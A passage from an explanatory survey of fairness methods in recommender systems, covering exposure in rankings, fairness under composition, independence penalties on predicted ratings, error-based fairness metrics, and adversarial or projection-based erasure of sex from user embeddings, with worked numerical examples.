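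Let Z be a user's embedding and R the list the system computes from it. If Z is independent of sex, then for any list ℓ,

$$\Pr(R=\ell \mid A=\text{woman}) = \sum_z \Pr(R=\ell \mid Z=z)\,\Pr(Z=z \mid A=\text{woman})$$

The first factor in the sum is the same for men because the system uses nothing about a user except Z. The second is the same for men because Z is independent of sex. Men and women therefore have the same chance of getting any particular list, which is called recommendation independence. For the same reason, the bank could apply any rule to the codes of Zemel and colleagues.

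The guarantee covers only recommendations computed from the embedding alone. It no longer holds if the job board also uses a postcode or today's search terms. The embedding as a whole must also be independent of sex, not just each of its numbers, because two numbers can each be useless for guessing someone's sex but reveal it in combination.

In practice, erasure is approximate. *Provably Fair Representations* (2017) bounds the parity gap of any decision made from the embeddings by how well the protected attribute can still be predicted from them. Suppose the best possible predictor of sex is wrong 45 per cent of the time on average across the two groups. Then a recommender using those embeddings cannot show any job to women and men at rates more than 10 percentage points apart (1 − 2 × 0.45 = 0.10). The bound is hard to apply because engineers can test only the predictors they have trained,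 and a stronger one might do better.

Recommending an advert equally often to two groups also does not mean serving them equally well. Suppose that 50 of 100 women and 50 of 100 men want nursing jobs, so parity need not reduce accuracy. The erased embedding marks the 50 interested women. It also marks 50 men, but at random, perhaps because the board has recorded few clicks by men on healthcare jobs and so has little data on which men like them. The mark is equally common in both groups, so it is independent of sex. The board recommends the advert to 50 people in each group, but its decisions are correct for all the women and only half the men.

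Zhao and Gordon show when this can happen. The difference between two groups' error rates is at most the sum of three things: how unpredictable the outcome remains within each group, how much the embeddings differ between groups, and how much the best prediction rules for the two groups differ. Erasure removes only the difference in embeddings. In the nursing example, the unpredictability of the men's preferences accounts for the whole gap. In a 2019 test on US census data, they trained a neural network to predict high income while hiding sex. At the strongest setting, the parity gap fell from 18.9 points to 2.8, but the difference in error rates fell only from 11.5 points to 11.2.

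The guarantee does not protect employers. A job board that showed every user the same ten adverts, all from white-owned firms, would satisfy recommendation independence.

### Exposure in a ranked list

Fairness to providers needs some measure of what a place on a list is worth. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, use exposure, the attention an item can expect from the positions it occupies. They borrow a convention from the evaluation of search engines, under which position j is worth 1/log₂(1 + j):

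| Position | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 1.00 | 0.63 | 0.50 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.36 |

In their main example, a website ranks six applicants for a software job. Three men have relevance scores of 0.80, 0.79 and 0.78, and three women have 0.77, 0.76 and 0.75. A score of 0.77 means that 77 per cent of the employers who make this search would find the applicant relevant. Sorting by relevance is best for employers, and it puts the three men in the top three positions.

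The men then get an average exposure of 0.71 and the women 0.39. The women are about 4 per cent less relevant but receive 45 per cent less exposure. (The paper's text gives the shortfall as 30 per cent, which does not match its formula.) Sorting uses only the order of the scores, so the woman in fourth place would be there whether she trailed the man above her by 0.01 or by 0.5. Singh and Joachims add that her small disadvantage might come from 3 per cent of employers being biased against women.

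Since only one applicant can be first, no fixed list solves the problem. Singh and Joachims therefore let the system draw a ranking at random for each employer. If P_ij is the probability that applicant i appears in position j, and v_j is the value of that position, then

$$\text{Exposure}(i) = \sum_j P_{ij}\, v_j$$

The operator can now set conditions on each group's average exposure. Equal exposure gives both groups 0.55. Exposure in proportion to relevance gives the men 0.56 and the women 0.54. The operator can achieve the proportional split by putting the men first for 53 per cent of employers and the women first for the rest.

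Singh and Joachims's method does somewhat better for employers. It searches all possible tables of probabilities for the most useful one that meets the condition, then splits that table into ordinary rankings to draw from. In a nearly identical example, equal exposure lowered the standard measure of ranking quality by only 0.4 per cent.

That loss is small because the six applicants' scores are so close. If the women's scores were 0.03, 0.02 and 0.01, equal exposure would still produce the same ranking, and about every second place would go to someone almost no employer wants. Proportional exposure avoids this, but it isn't always achievable. With three applicants in each group, the group on top can get at most 1.8 times the average exposure of the group below. If the men were twice as relevant as the women, they would fall short of their proportional share even if all three always ranked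 above the women.

### Fairness averaged over many lists

A fair average for a group can hide large differences within it, since one of the three men might always come third. Biega, Gummadi and Weikum (2018), in *Equity of Attention*, apply the proportional rule to individuals, and they spread it over a series of lists. Their condition, called amortised fairness, is that

$$\frac{\sum_l a_i^l}{\sum_l r_i^l} \ \text{ is the same for every } i$$

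where a is the attention that person i receives in list l and r is that person's relevance there.

Suppose two applicants are ranked in a list where the top place gets 60 per cent of the attention and the bottom place gets 40 per cent. If they are equally relevant, any fixed order is unfair to one of them, but alternating the order gives each of them half the attention. If one deserves 55 per cent, that applicant should be on top in three lists out of four (0.75 × 60 + 0.25 × 40 = 55). If one deserves 70 per cent, no series of lists can provide it, because being on top every time brings only 60 per cent.

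To do this, the system tracks each person's total attention and total relevance. Before it shows a new list, it picks the order that would leave the smallest gap between the two, summed over everyone. Someone who has received too little attention for their relevance moves up. A minimum quality for each list prevents the system from putting a very weak candidate first to make up for a past shortfall. If the minimum is 100 per cent, the system can only swap candidates who are tied.

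The weak point is the measure of relevance, which Biega and colleagues take from the system's own predictions, calling them the "currently best available ground truth". If the system has learned from a recruiter's clicks to undervalue women, exposure in proportion to relevance preserves the prejudice, just as equal opportunity did. Where one suspects such a bias and can't confidently correct it, they suggest giving everyone equal attention.

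*Beyond Exposure* (2026) points out that providers with equal exposure need not earn equal incomes. The averages also don't record whose attention an applicant gets, so they would miss the kind of steering that Ekstrand and colleagues imagined on a rental site.

### Why adjusting individual scores is not enough

When the bank adjusted its cut-offs, it could judge each applicant separately. The nearest equivalent for a ranking is to train a model, with some allowance for fairness, to give each item one score, and then to sort by score. This design is popular, but *Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026) proves that it cannot always reach the best available trade-off between usefulness and fairness within a list, even with unlimited data.

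Suppose all candidates are equally relevant and appear in lists of four. A model that scores them by relevance and sex must put either all the women first or all the men first. In a list with one woman and three men, the gap in average exposure between the sexes is 0.48 if the woman goes first and 0.28 if the men do. In a list with one man and three women, the gap is smaller if the women go first, so neither order is better for both lists. Placing the only woman or the only man second would reduce the gap to about 0.01 in either list.

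Adding randomness does not make the approach fair. If the system ordered these candidates by lottery, the average gap within a list would be 0.24. The approach fails because it scores each candidate without regard to the others, while the fairness of a list depends on everyone in it.

Singh and colleagues recommend learning relevance first and then building each list as a whole. Their program fills the places one at a time, keeping the few best partial lists. On small artificial data, where they could check every possible order, it came close to the best trade-off. The theorem does not apply to fairness conditions on the scores themselves, such as a requirement that scores reveal little about group membership. Such conditions are closer to attribute erasure and do not control exposure.

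### When attention is unwelcome

Exposure is usually good for a job applicant, but it may not be for someone on a dating site. A result in *Signed Exposure* (Leshchikova, Kuskova and colleagues, 2026) deals with that second case. The paper considers a platform that decides which users receive messages from other people's automated agents, which some users welcome and others find a burden.

They prove that if the groups differ in willingness, the platform generally cannot give both groups equal contact and equal amounts of unwanted contact. The reasoning resembles that of the nursing example. A platform with a limited number of messages to send will start with the most willing users in each group. To reach the same share of a less willing group, it has to contact people who are less likely to want the message. The two kinds of equality are compatible only if the people contacted in each group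 would be equally willing on average.

How far equal contact conflicts with equal unwanted contact depends on how selective the platform is. In a survey of 2,499 users of a dating platform, women were less willing than men to deal with another person's agent. If the platform contacted a tenth of all users, contacting women and men at the same rate would give women about 1.7 times as much unwanted contact per head as men. To equalise unwanted contact, the platform would have to contact women at 70 per cent of the rate for men. If it contacted half of all users, equal contact would give women 1.13 times as much unwanted contact per head, and equalising unwanted contact would mean contacting women at 91 per cent of the rate for men.

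Equal contact would reduce the number of welcome contacts the platform could make by only 0.2 to 2.3 per cent. Efficiency is therefore a minor consideration, and the hard choice is between two ideas of fairness. But the theorem assumes that the platform knows how willing each person is. Leshchikova and colleagues also show that when the platform's estimates are noisier for one group, that group can get more contact even though its recipients are chosen less well. Measuring only exposure could make this look like an improvement.

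### Fair parts that make an unfair whole

Most web pages combine the output of several systems. Dwork and Ilvento (2018) prove in *Fairness Under Composition* that the combined result can be unfair even if each system is fair by itself. They mostly use individual fairness, the rule that similar people should have similar chances, with a separate measure of similarity for each task.

Consider a page with one advertising slot, for which an employer and a household-goods shop compete. The shop bids more, so it wins whenever both want the slot. Two visitors are equally qualified for the job, but one of them has just had a baby and buys far more household goods. The shop bids for the new mother 80 per cent of the time and for the other visitor 20 per cent of the time, which is fair by its own standard, because they really do differ as shoppers. The employer bids for each of them half the time.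 With p for the shop's chance of bidding and p′ for the employer's,

$$\Pr(\text{job advert}) = (1-p)\,p'$$

This is 0.2 × 0.5 = 10 per cent for the new mother and 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent for the other visitor. The employer treated both visitors identically, and an auditor who examined either advertiser alone would find nothing wrong.

The theorem is that such failures are possible for any two tasks with non-trivial measures of similarity, under any rule for deciding who wins the slot. But not every pair of advertisers will produce one. For example, if the shop were equally interested in both visitors, the employer's advert would reach them equally often.

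Measuring results by sex may not reveal the problem. Suppose the employer wants to reach 40 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women, and 50 of the women are new mothers for whom the shop always outbids it. The employer notices that it is reaching too few women, raises its bids for women in general, and ends up reaching 40 of the 50 who are not new mothers. Statistical parity by sex now holds, even though no new mother has seen the job. The employer probably can't check for this, because collecting data on who has children may be illegal.

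Dwork and Ilvento offer a remedy that requires no cooperation between advertisers. The platform first picks an advertiser by a lottery that ignores who the visitor is, and only that advertiser then decides whether to bid. With even odds, the job advert reaches each visitor 25 per cent of the time. But more slots stay empty, and the new mother sees an advert 65 per cent of the time, down from 90 per cent. This helps to explain why a platform that sells advertising might not adopt the idea.

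Repetition can also widen the difference between two people's chances beyond what their qualifications justify. Dwork and Ilvento give the example of students who apply to several colleges and need only one offer, but the same arithmetic applies to a job board. Suppose two job seekers differ enough in their qualifications to justify a five-point difference in their chances, so a certain job has a 10 per cent chance of appearing on one person's daily list and a 5 per cent chance of appearing on the other's. Over ten days, if the lists are independent, the chance of seeing the job at least once is 65 per cent for the first person and 40 per cent for the second. Averaging over many lists works well when attention adds up, as it does for a musician collecting plays, but it can work badly when only one success matters.

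### When fairness to items costs users little

Guaranteeing each item a share of recommendations means some users will not get their favourite. Greenwood, Chiniah and Garg (2024), in *User-item fairness tradeoffs in recommendations*, study how much these users lose. In their model, each user sees one item. The system first makes the worst-off item as well off as possible, then does the same for the worst-off user within that limit. The price of fairness is the share of the worst-off user's benefit that is lost because of the guarantee.

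With two items, how much users lose to item fairness depends on whether they agree. If half of them love the first item and half love the second, giving everyone their favourite is also fairest to the items, so users lose nothing. If all of them love the first and hardly care for the second, the fullest guarantee shows each item half the time, and users lose nearly half their benefit. Greenwood and colleagues prove a version of this for any number of items and two types of user with exactly opposite tastes. The loss is smallest when the two types are equally common, and it rises as one type comes to dominate. They advise operators to apply guarantees across the whole user base rather than within groups of like-minded users.

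New users are a harder case because the system can underestimate their loss. Suppose one type of user values a ward nurse job at 10, a school cook job at 1 and a forklift job at almost nothing, and the other type has the nurse and forklift values reversed. The system has no data on a new user, so it uses the average values, which are about 5 for nurse, 1 for cook and 5 for forklift driver. If someone has to be shown the cook job, a known user would lose 90 per cent of their benefit. A new user would lose just as much, but their estimated loss is only 80 per cent, which favours picking them.

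In the theorem's worst case, such misjudged preferences can cause an almost total loss of benefit under the guarantee, though the loss need never exceed half without it. When Greenwood and colleagues built a trial recommender for computer science papers, newcomers already received such poor recommendations that the guarantee did not add to the harm on average. Users in general lost fairly little benefit until the guarantee reached about 90 per cent of its maximum.

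The restriction to one item per user matters a great deal. Seputis, Timans and Verma (2026), in *Equity by Design?*, ran a similar model with longer lists on film ratings, Amazon reviews and simulated data. Fairness to items again took almost nothing from users when each was shown one item, but with ten items the fullest guarantee cut users' average benefit by 15 to 25 per cent. Their explanation is that a user may have one excellent match among the neglected items but is unlikely to have ten. They have not proved this, and in their model all ten places get equal attention, so the loss in a real ranked list could be different.

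Greenwood and colleagues also assume that a good recommendation benefits the user and the item equally. *Give the Long-tail More SPACE* (2026) studies apps that recommend places to visit, where users may be unable to act on a recommendation. If the app guarantees every café exposure without checking who can get there, it may fill people's lists with cafés they cannot reach. The paper proves that the ratio of the benefit users could have had to the benefit they get then has no upper limit. The distant cafés do not benefit either, because the exposure brings them no extra customers.

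## Experiments that equalise ratings or service quality between user groups

In 2012, the Japanese group that had designed the prejudice remover made one of the first attempts to carry a bias-removal method over from classifiers to recommenders. Discrimination was only part of their concern. In *Efficiency Improvement of Neutrality-Enhanced Recommendation*, Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2013) wanted to weaken the filter bubble, the narrowing of what people see when a system learns from their past choices. Eli Pariser, who coined the term, used his own Facebook account as an example. The site at first suggested both conservatives and progressives as friends, but he picked progressives more often, and without his permission it gradually dropped conservatives from the suggestions.

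The remedy lets the user name one thing the system must ignore, such as political views, sex or a film's release date. The user has to choose, because a system that ignored everything would have no reason to recommend one item over another. A friend recommender that ignores politics can still favour people from the user's home town.

### A penalty on predicted ratings

The method starts from the user and item embeddings of ordinary collaborative filtering and adds three numbers to the dot product: an overall average μ, a number b for how generously the user rates, and a number c for how well people like the item in general. The predicted rating is

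$$\hat{r}_{ui} = \mu + b_u + c_i + p_u \cdot q_i$$

The system keeps two full sets of these numbers, one for each value of the sensitive feature A. It learns both by minimising

$$\sum (r - \hat{r})^2 \;-\; \eta\,\text{ind}(\hat{r}, A) \;+\; \text{a standard term against overfitting}$$

where "ind" grows as the predicted ratings become more independent of A, and η sets how much that counts, as it did in the prejudice remover.

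The first version measured independence by mutual information, again as in the classifier. This turned out to be far too slow. A classifier has two possible outputs, but predicted ratings can take any value on a scale, and the group had no easy formula for which way to adjust the model. Their program had not finished with 100,000 records after several days. A cruder penalty, called mean matching, took minutes:

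$$\text{ind} = -\big(\text{mean}_0(\hat{r}) - \text{mean}_1(\hat{r})\big)^2$$

Here mean₀ and mean₁ are the average predicted ratings for the two values of A, for example older and newer films.

Predicted ratings can reveal the attribute even when the group averages are equal. Suppose the system predicts ratings of 3, 3.5 and 4 for three older films and 2, 3.5 and 5 for three newer ones. Both averages are 3.5, so the penalty is zero. But a predicted rating of 5 identifies a film as newer, and a service that recommends only films predicted above 4.5 would never recommend an older one.

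Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2018), in *Recommendation Independence*, therefore developed penalties that also compare the spread of the ratings. One of them treats each group's predicted ratings as a bell curve and measures how little the two curves overlap:

$$-\ln \int \sqrt{\Pr(\hat{r} \mid A=0)\,\Pr(\hat{r} \mid A=1)}\; d\hat{r}$$

For the six films this distance is about 0.26, so training would keep pushing the two groups together after mean matching had stopped. The other penalty uses mutual information again, but the bell-curve assumption makes it quick to calculate.

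The group also tried building independence into a probability model of how ratings arise, without a penalty, but this worked less well. Abdollahpouri and colleagues explain that the model guaranteed that ratings drawn at random from its probabilities would be independent of the sensitive feature, but a recommender outputs the average rating under those probabilities, which could still depend on that feature.

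### What independence cost in accuracy

Kamishima and Akaho (2016), in *Independence Enhanced Recommender System by a Post-Process Approach*, tested mean matching on three sets of ratings. MovieLens has about a million film ratings from 6,040 users. Flixster has 8.2 million film ratings, 47 per cent of which are for the most-rated 1 per cent of films. In the third set, 5,000 people each rated ten of 100 kinds of sushi. The error in the table is the average distance between predicted and actual ratings. Dependence is the area between the two groups' cumulative distributions of predicted ratings, which is zero if the distributions match exactly.

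| Data and sensitive feature | Error before | Error after | Dependence before | Dependence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, film older than 1990 | 0.687 | 0.697 | 0.1662 | 0.0271 |
| MovieLens, user's sex | 0.691 | 0.694 | 0.0319 | 0.0050 |
| Flixster, film in the top 1 per cent | 0.645 | 0.653 | 0.1416 | 0.0165 |
| Sushi, user in their teens | 0.918 | 0.926 | 0.2445 | 0.0256 |
| Sushi, user's sex | 0.922 | 0.925 | 0.0739 | 0.0321 |
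| Sushi, seafood or not | 0.908 | 0.925 | 0.3306 | 0.2002 |

The error rose by less than 2 per cent in all six cases, and dependence fell by more than 80 per cent in four of them. Dependence fell least for seafood, by only 39 per cent, and seafood also had the largest loss of accuracy.

Kamishima and Akaho's main interest was a simpler correction that leaves the trained model alone and adjusts its predictions afterwards:

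$$\hat{r}' = \frac{\text{sd}}{\text{sd}_a}\,(\hat{r} - \text{mean}_a) + \text{mean}$$

Suppose predicted ratings for older films average 3.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and those for all films average 3.6 with a standard deviation of 0.6. An older film with a prediction of 4.3 is one standard deviation above its group's average, so the adjustment moves it to 4.2, one standard deviation above the overall average. The adjustment reduced dependence about as well as mean matching did, and its error was the same or slightly lower in all six tests. An operator could add it to an existing recommender without retraining.

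So a method designed for classifiers does transfer easily to recommenders, in the sense that it runs on them and reduces the measure it targets. But only half of these tests concern users. The others concern films or sushi, where it isn't obvious that independence is fair to anybody. Kamishima and Akaho note that older films tend to get higher ratings because mostly the classics are still watched. A user who asks the system to ignore release dates therefore gives up some information about quality, which may be a reasonable request but has little to do with discrimination.

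### Equal ratings and unequal lists

In the MovieLens results, predicted ratings depended surprisingly little on users' sex even before correction, about a fifth as much as on release date. Men and women may well like different films, but their predicted ratings, pooled over all films, hardly differ.

Pooling each group's predicted ratings across items can hide the fact that the two groups get opposite recommendations. Suppose a job board has two adverts and predicts that every woman would rate the nursing job 5 and the forklift job 1, and that every man would do the reverse. Half of each sex's predicted ratings are 5 and half are 1, so the two distributions are identical and all of the penalties above are zero. Yet the board puts nursing first for every woman and forklift driving first for every man.

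This is recommendation independence for predicted ratings, which is much weaker than the independence of whole lists that perfect attribute erasure would give. To prevent the split, the penalty would have to compare the sexes separately for each advert. That would be statistical parity for each job, which makes mistakes unavoidable wherever the groups want different things. Independence probably appears to sacrifice so little in the table partly because the condition is so weak.

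Even when the sensitive feature belongs to the items, a recommender shows only the items with the highest predictions. Kamishima and Akaho point out that their correction uses only the average and spread of the two distributions. If older films have a few very high predictions and newer ones have many fairly high ones, the two groups can have the same average and spread but still get very different numbers of places in a top ten.

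### Equal errors instead of equal ratings

Yao and Huang (2017), in *New Fairness Metrics for Recommendation that Embrace Differences*, a short version of their *Beyond Parity*, argue that parity makes sense only if preferences are unrelated to the protected attribute, which is often not the case in recommendation. Their example is a university that recommends courses. Few women take science and engineering courses, so a recommender has little data on the women who would enjoy them and may underestimate their interest. On this view, it is unfair to predict women's preferences less accurately than men's, but not unfair in itself to predict different ratings for the two groups.

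Their main measure, value unfairness, compares the errors for each course and averages over all n courses:

$$U_{\text{val}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}\Big|\big(E_w[\hat{r}]_j - E_w[r]_j\big) - \big(E_m[\hat{r}]_j - E_m[r]_j\big)\Big|$$

E_w[r̂]_j is the average rating the system predicts women would give course j, E_w[r]_j is the average they actually give, and E_m[r̂]_j and E_m[r]_j are the corresponding averages for men.

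Suppose women would rate a physics course 3.5 on average and the system predicts 3.0, while men would rate it 4.2 and the system predicts 4.4. The errors are −0.5 and +0.2, which differ by 0.7, so this course contributes 0.7. Predicting any single rating for both sexes would satisfy parity, but the course would still contribute 0.7 because the real averages differ by that much.

Yao and Huang define three variants. Absolute unfairness compares the size of the errors and ignores their direction, so the physics course scores 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Underestimation unfairness counts only predictions that are too low, which gives 0.5 − 0 = 0.5. This variant suits cases where missing a good recommendation is worse than getting a useless one, as it surely is for a student choosing a degree. Overestimation unfairness counts only predictions that are too high, which gives 0.2.

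All four measures use group averages, so errors within a group can cancel out. If the system underrates physics for the women who love it and overrates it for the women who don't, the course can look fair to women as a group. The measures are also zero if the system is equally wrong about everyone.

### Results on simulated students and real film ratings

Testing a measure of this kind properly requires knowing how people would have rated the items they never rated. Yao and Huang therefore simulated 400 students and 300 courses. In the most lopsided version, four in five men enjoy science and engineering, but only one in five women do. The probability that a student likes a given course in these subjects is 0.8 if the student enjoys the subjects and 0.2 otherwise. On average, a woman likes a given science course with a probability of 0.32 and a man with a probability of 0.68, so any system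 that predicts equal interest is mistaken.

The simulated students also rate some kinds of course more often than others. For example, men who enjoy science rate half the science courses but only 5 per cent of those that appeal mainly to women. With standard training, every measure except the parity gap was lowest when the groups were the same size and rated courses equally often, and highest when neither was true.

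Yao and Huang then added each measure to the training objective as a penalty, as Kamishima's group had done with the independence term. They repeated the test on MovieLens, using 2,953 users and 1,006 films from five genres whose audiences differ by sex, such as romance and science fiction. The parity gap here is the difference between the average predicted ratings for men and women.

| Penalty | Simulation: error | Value unfairness | Parity gap | MovieLens: error | Value unfairness | Parity gap |
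|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.317 | 0.649 | 0.362 | 0.887 | 0.234 | 0.036 |
| Value unfairness | 0.130 | 0.245 | 0.324 | 0.886 | 0.223 | 0.041 |
| Parity gap | 0.324 | 0.697 | 0.251 | 0.887 | 0.236 | 0.010 |

In the simulation, penalising value unfairness reduced it by 62 per cent and cut prediction error by more than half, although improving fairness usually reduces accuracy. One likely reason is that the simulated tastes follow group membership by design, so a penalty based on group averages gives the model useful information about the students. The parity penalty narrowed the parity gap by 31 per cent but made value unfairness slightly worse, which is consistent with the argument against parity.

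Penalising overestimation and underestimation together came close to the best result on every measure except parity. Most of the unequal error in the simulation was overestimation (0.544, against 0.107 for underestimation), although the experiment was motivated by the concern that a system would underestimate women's interest in science.

On MovieLens the benefit almost disappears. The value penalty reduced value unfairness by about 5 per cent, barely more than the reported margins of error, and accuracy hardly changed. The parity penalty still improved parity but had almost no effect on the other measures. These results don't refute the argument against parity, but they are weak evidence that the new penalties help real users. MovieLens also can't reveal the problem that Yao and Huang started from. It has ratings only for films that people chose to watch and rate, so if women never came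 across films they would have loved, the test data would not show it.

The choice between the two approaches depends largely on whether one trusts the ratings, just as the choice between parity and equal opportunity in lending depends on whether one trusts the repayment records. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (2021) links Kamishima's method to the view that groups are alike underneath and that differences in the data come from bias. This view is plausible for job candidates' abilities but harder to defend for taste in films, and the assumption that people like seafood sushi as much as other kinds is just a guess.

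### Comparing the quality of service

Neither approach directly measures whether the two groups get equally good lists. Ekstrand and Pera (2022), in *Matching Consumer Fairness Objectives & Strategies for RecSys*, call this third goal equity of utility. Researchers usually check it by computing a standard list-quality score or the click rate separately for each group. Ekstrand and Pera classify recommendation independence separately, as a safeguard against stereotyped recommendations.

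Ekstrand, Tian and others showed in 2018 that recommenders can perform differently for users of different ages and sexes. Ekstrand and Pera give a plausible reason why recommendations may not suit children. Adults produce most of the activity on sites like Goodreads and Amazon, so the algorithms learn mainly from them. *Fairness in Ranking* describes research on a similar gap between active and inactive users. Active users supply more of the data, so recommendations can suit inactive users less well.

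Averaging error over ratings, the usual way of reporting accuracy, can hide such gaps. Suppose ten heavy users have given 1,000 ratings each, 100 light users have given ten each, and the system's average error is 0.5 for the heavy users and 1.0 for the light ones. The overall error is 0.55 when averaged over ratings but 0.95 when averaged over people. Ekstrand and Pera count averaging over people as a form of consumer fairness because it gives everyone's experience the same weight.

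Comparing groups also assumes that the same score means the same thing for each of them. A good book recommendation for a child has to be readable, and in a school it should perhaps relate to what the class has covered, but clicks measure neither. A site could therefore find equal click rates for adults and children while recommending books that many of the children cannot finish. "Children" may also be too broad a group, since what young people want from books and songs changes a good deal between early childhood and adulthood.

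### Why closing the gap can miss the fault

Ekstrand and Pera object to treating a gap in recommendation quality like the bank's gap in approvals and adding a penalty for it. They argue that in most domains users do not compete for good recommendations, so the inequality is a symptom of the actual fault, which is that the system serves some people badly.

Suppose a music service has equal numbers of older and younger listeners, and its recommendations score 0.80 for quality among older listeners and 0.60 among younger ones. An engineer trains the system to maximise average quality minus the gap between the groups, which is currently 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. If the system gives older listeners worse music until their score also falls to 0.60, the engineer's measure rises to 0.60 even though nobody gets better music. Do and colleagues warned against this kind of equality.

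Such losses can happen in practice. Ekstrand and Pera cite a 2021 reranking method by Yunqi Li and others that reduced the difference between groups but significantly lowered quality for the majority group. Yao and Huang's penalties carry the same risk, since predictions that are equally bad for both groups also avoid them, but overall error didn't rise noticeably in either of their experiments when they penalised unequal errors.

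The simplest fix is to use an objective that never rewards making a group worse off. For instance, the engineer could maximise the product of the two groups' scores, which starts at 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.48. Worsening the older listeners' music until their score is also 0.60 lowers the product to 0.36. Raising the younger listeners' score by 0.10 increases it to 0.56, while the same gain for the older listeners increases it only to 0.54, so the objective favours improvements for the worse-served group.

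Ekstrand and Pera also want engineers to find out why a group gets poor recommendations before they change the algorithm. If a music service does badly in one region because it has poor information about local songs, the remedy is to improve that information, which an engineer might not think of as fairness work. For some users the problem is the interface. A site that doesn't work with a screen reader is unfair to blind users, however good its recommendations are. One experimental television system let children hold up a toy truck to get programmes about trucks. If one product can't suit everybody, a company can build a second, as Spotify did with Spotify Kids.

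The objection is limited to "most domains". A job board is a likely exception, because attractive vacancies are scarce and the board has to decide how to share them, which is the kind of choice classification methods were designed for.

For most other cases, Ekstrand and Pera recommend matching the method to the harm. The method can be an algorithmic correction, and they give the example of removing group membership from user embeddings to make recommendations less stereotyped.

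## Experiments that erase the protected attribute from user profiles

User profiles often have no field for sex to delete, because the site never asked for it. But sex can still be inferred from the films someone has watched, the songs they have played, or the wording of their résumé. Experiments with attribute erasure therefore measure how well sex can be predicted from this data, then try to hide it while keeping the recommendations useful.

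### What a history gives away

Many items lean towards one group. Escobedo, Moscati and colleagues (2024), in *Making Alice Appear Like Bob*, score the lean of each item as

$$\frac{\text{share of men who chose it} - \text{share of women who chose it}}{\text{the larger of the two shares}}$$

A film that 30 per cent of men and 10 per cent of women have watched scores 0.67, and one that is equally popular with both scores zero. A single film is weak evidence of a user's gender, but the evidence accumulates over many films. If someone has seen five films that are each 1.5 times as popular with men as with women, and each choice of film is independent of the others, the odds that this person is a man are multiplied by 1.5⁵, or about 7.6. The average history in the MovieLens data contains about 165 films.

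Researchers mostly use balanced accuracy and AUC to measure how well a program can guess the protected attribute. When the attribute is gender, balanced accuracy is the average of the share of women and the share of men the program classifies correctly, so random guessing gets 50 per cent. AUC is the probability that the program gives a randomly chosen woman a higher score for being a woman than it gives a randomly chosen man, so random guessing gets 0.5.

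*Personalized Counterfactual Fairness in Recommendation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that MovieLens user embeddings alone predicted sex with an AUC of 0.79, age group with 0.84 and occupation with 0.61. *Unlearning Protected User Attributes in Recommendations with Adversarial Training* (Ganhör, Penz and colleagues, 2022) reports similar balanced accuracy in predicting sex from music listening records (72 per cent) and from MovieLens (71 per cent).

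Résumés reveal far more about gender. In *Closing the Gender Wage Gap*, Rus, Luppes and colleagues (2022) predicted gender with an AUC of 0.94 from 900,000 recruitment-company résumés without names, addresses or dates. Replacing words like "she" and "woman" with neutral ones lowered the AUC only to 0.93.

Language models can now attempt the same guess without any labelled examples. Xin, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Recommendation Fairness without Sensitive Attributes Using Multi-Persona LLMs*, gave several models lists of the items people had chosen. The models' majority vote was right about sex for 76 per cent of MovieLens users and 72 per cent of users of the music site Last.fm. The MovieLens result is only slightly better than labelling everyone a man, which would be right for 72 per cent of its users.

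### Training one network to defeat another

Most of the experiments below use adversarial training, in which one neural network learns to hide what another is learning to find. An early example, according to the survey *Consumer-side Fairness in Recommender Systems* (2023), came from Resheff and others, who removed sex and age from ordinary collaborative-filtering embeddings in 2019 for reasons of both privacy and fairness. The version by Ganhör and colleagues works like this:

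1. An encoder takes a user's history, a long row of ones and zeros with a one for every film the user has watched, and compresses it into an embedding z.
2. A decoder tries to rebuild the row from z. The recommendation loss measures how badly it does. Unwatched films that the decoder scores highly become the recommendations.
3. A second network, the adversary, tries to guess the user's sex from z. The adversary's loss measures how badly it guesses.
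4. Training adjusts the adversary to guess better, and at the same time adjusts the encoder to make it guess worse.

In symbols, with f for the encoder, g for the decoder and h for the adversary, the aim is

$$\min_{f,\,g}\ \max_{h}\ \; L_{\text{rec}} - L_{\text{adv}}$$

The fourth step depends on gradient reversal. A gradient indicates how the loss would change if each of the network's parameters increased slightly, and training moves each parameter in the direction that lowers the loss. A layer between the embedding and the adversary passes the embedding forward unchanged but multiplies the adversary's gradient by −λ on the way back. The reversed gradient pushes the encoder's parameters in the direction that raises the adversary's loss.

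Suppose the first number in a woman's embedding reflects an interest in care work, and the adversary has learned that high values usually belong to women. The adversary's gradient for this number is −0.3, meaning that a higher value would reduce its loss. With λ set to 2, the layer multiplies this by −2, giving +0.6. The recommendation loss has a gradient of −0.2, because a higher value would also improve predictions of her clicks. The sum is +0.4, so training lowers the number. This makes it harder to identify her as a woman and somewhat harder to recommend jobs to her. With λ set to 0.5, the sum would be +0.15 − 0.2 = −0.05, and training would raise the number.

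When training ends, the researchers freeze the recommender, discard the adversary and train a new network, the attacker, to guess the attribute from the embeddings. The closer the attacker's guesses are to chance, the better the erasure. Like other methods that act during training, this method requires knowing the sex of the users in the training data.

### Projecting the attribute away

Projection achieves something similar with simple geometry. Islam, Keya and colleagues (2020), in *Neural Fair Collaborative Filtering*, average the embeddings of all the women, subtract the average for all the men, and scale the difference to length 1. This gives a direction v that points from the typical man to the typical woman. They then remove from each user's embedding p whatever lies along that direction:

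$$p' = p - (p \cdot v)\,v$$

On the job board from the first section, User 2's embedding was (2.0, 0.5). If women average (1.6, 0.6) and men (0.8, 1.2), then v is (0.8, −0.6) and p · v is 1.3. Subtracting 1.3 times v leaves (0.96, 1.28). The predicted rating for the care assistant job falls from 3.8 to 2.2, while warehouse picker rises from 1.6 to 2.4 and tops the list. User 2 liked care work, but the projection removed part of that preference because it correlates with sex.

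The example exaggerates the damage because its embeddings have only two numbers, so after the projection users can differ only in their position along one line. Islam and colleagues use embeddings of 128 numbers, which lose much less.

Subtracting one direction makes the two groups' averages equal but can leave other information about the attribute. Iterative null-space projection therefore trains a linear classifier to predict the attribute, removes the direction that classifier relies on, and repeats both steps on what remains until the predictions are poor enough.

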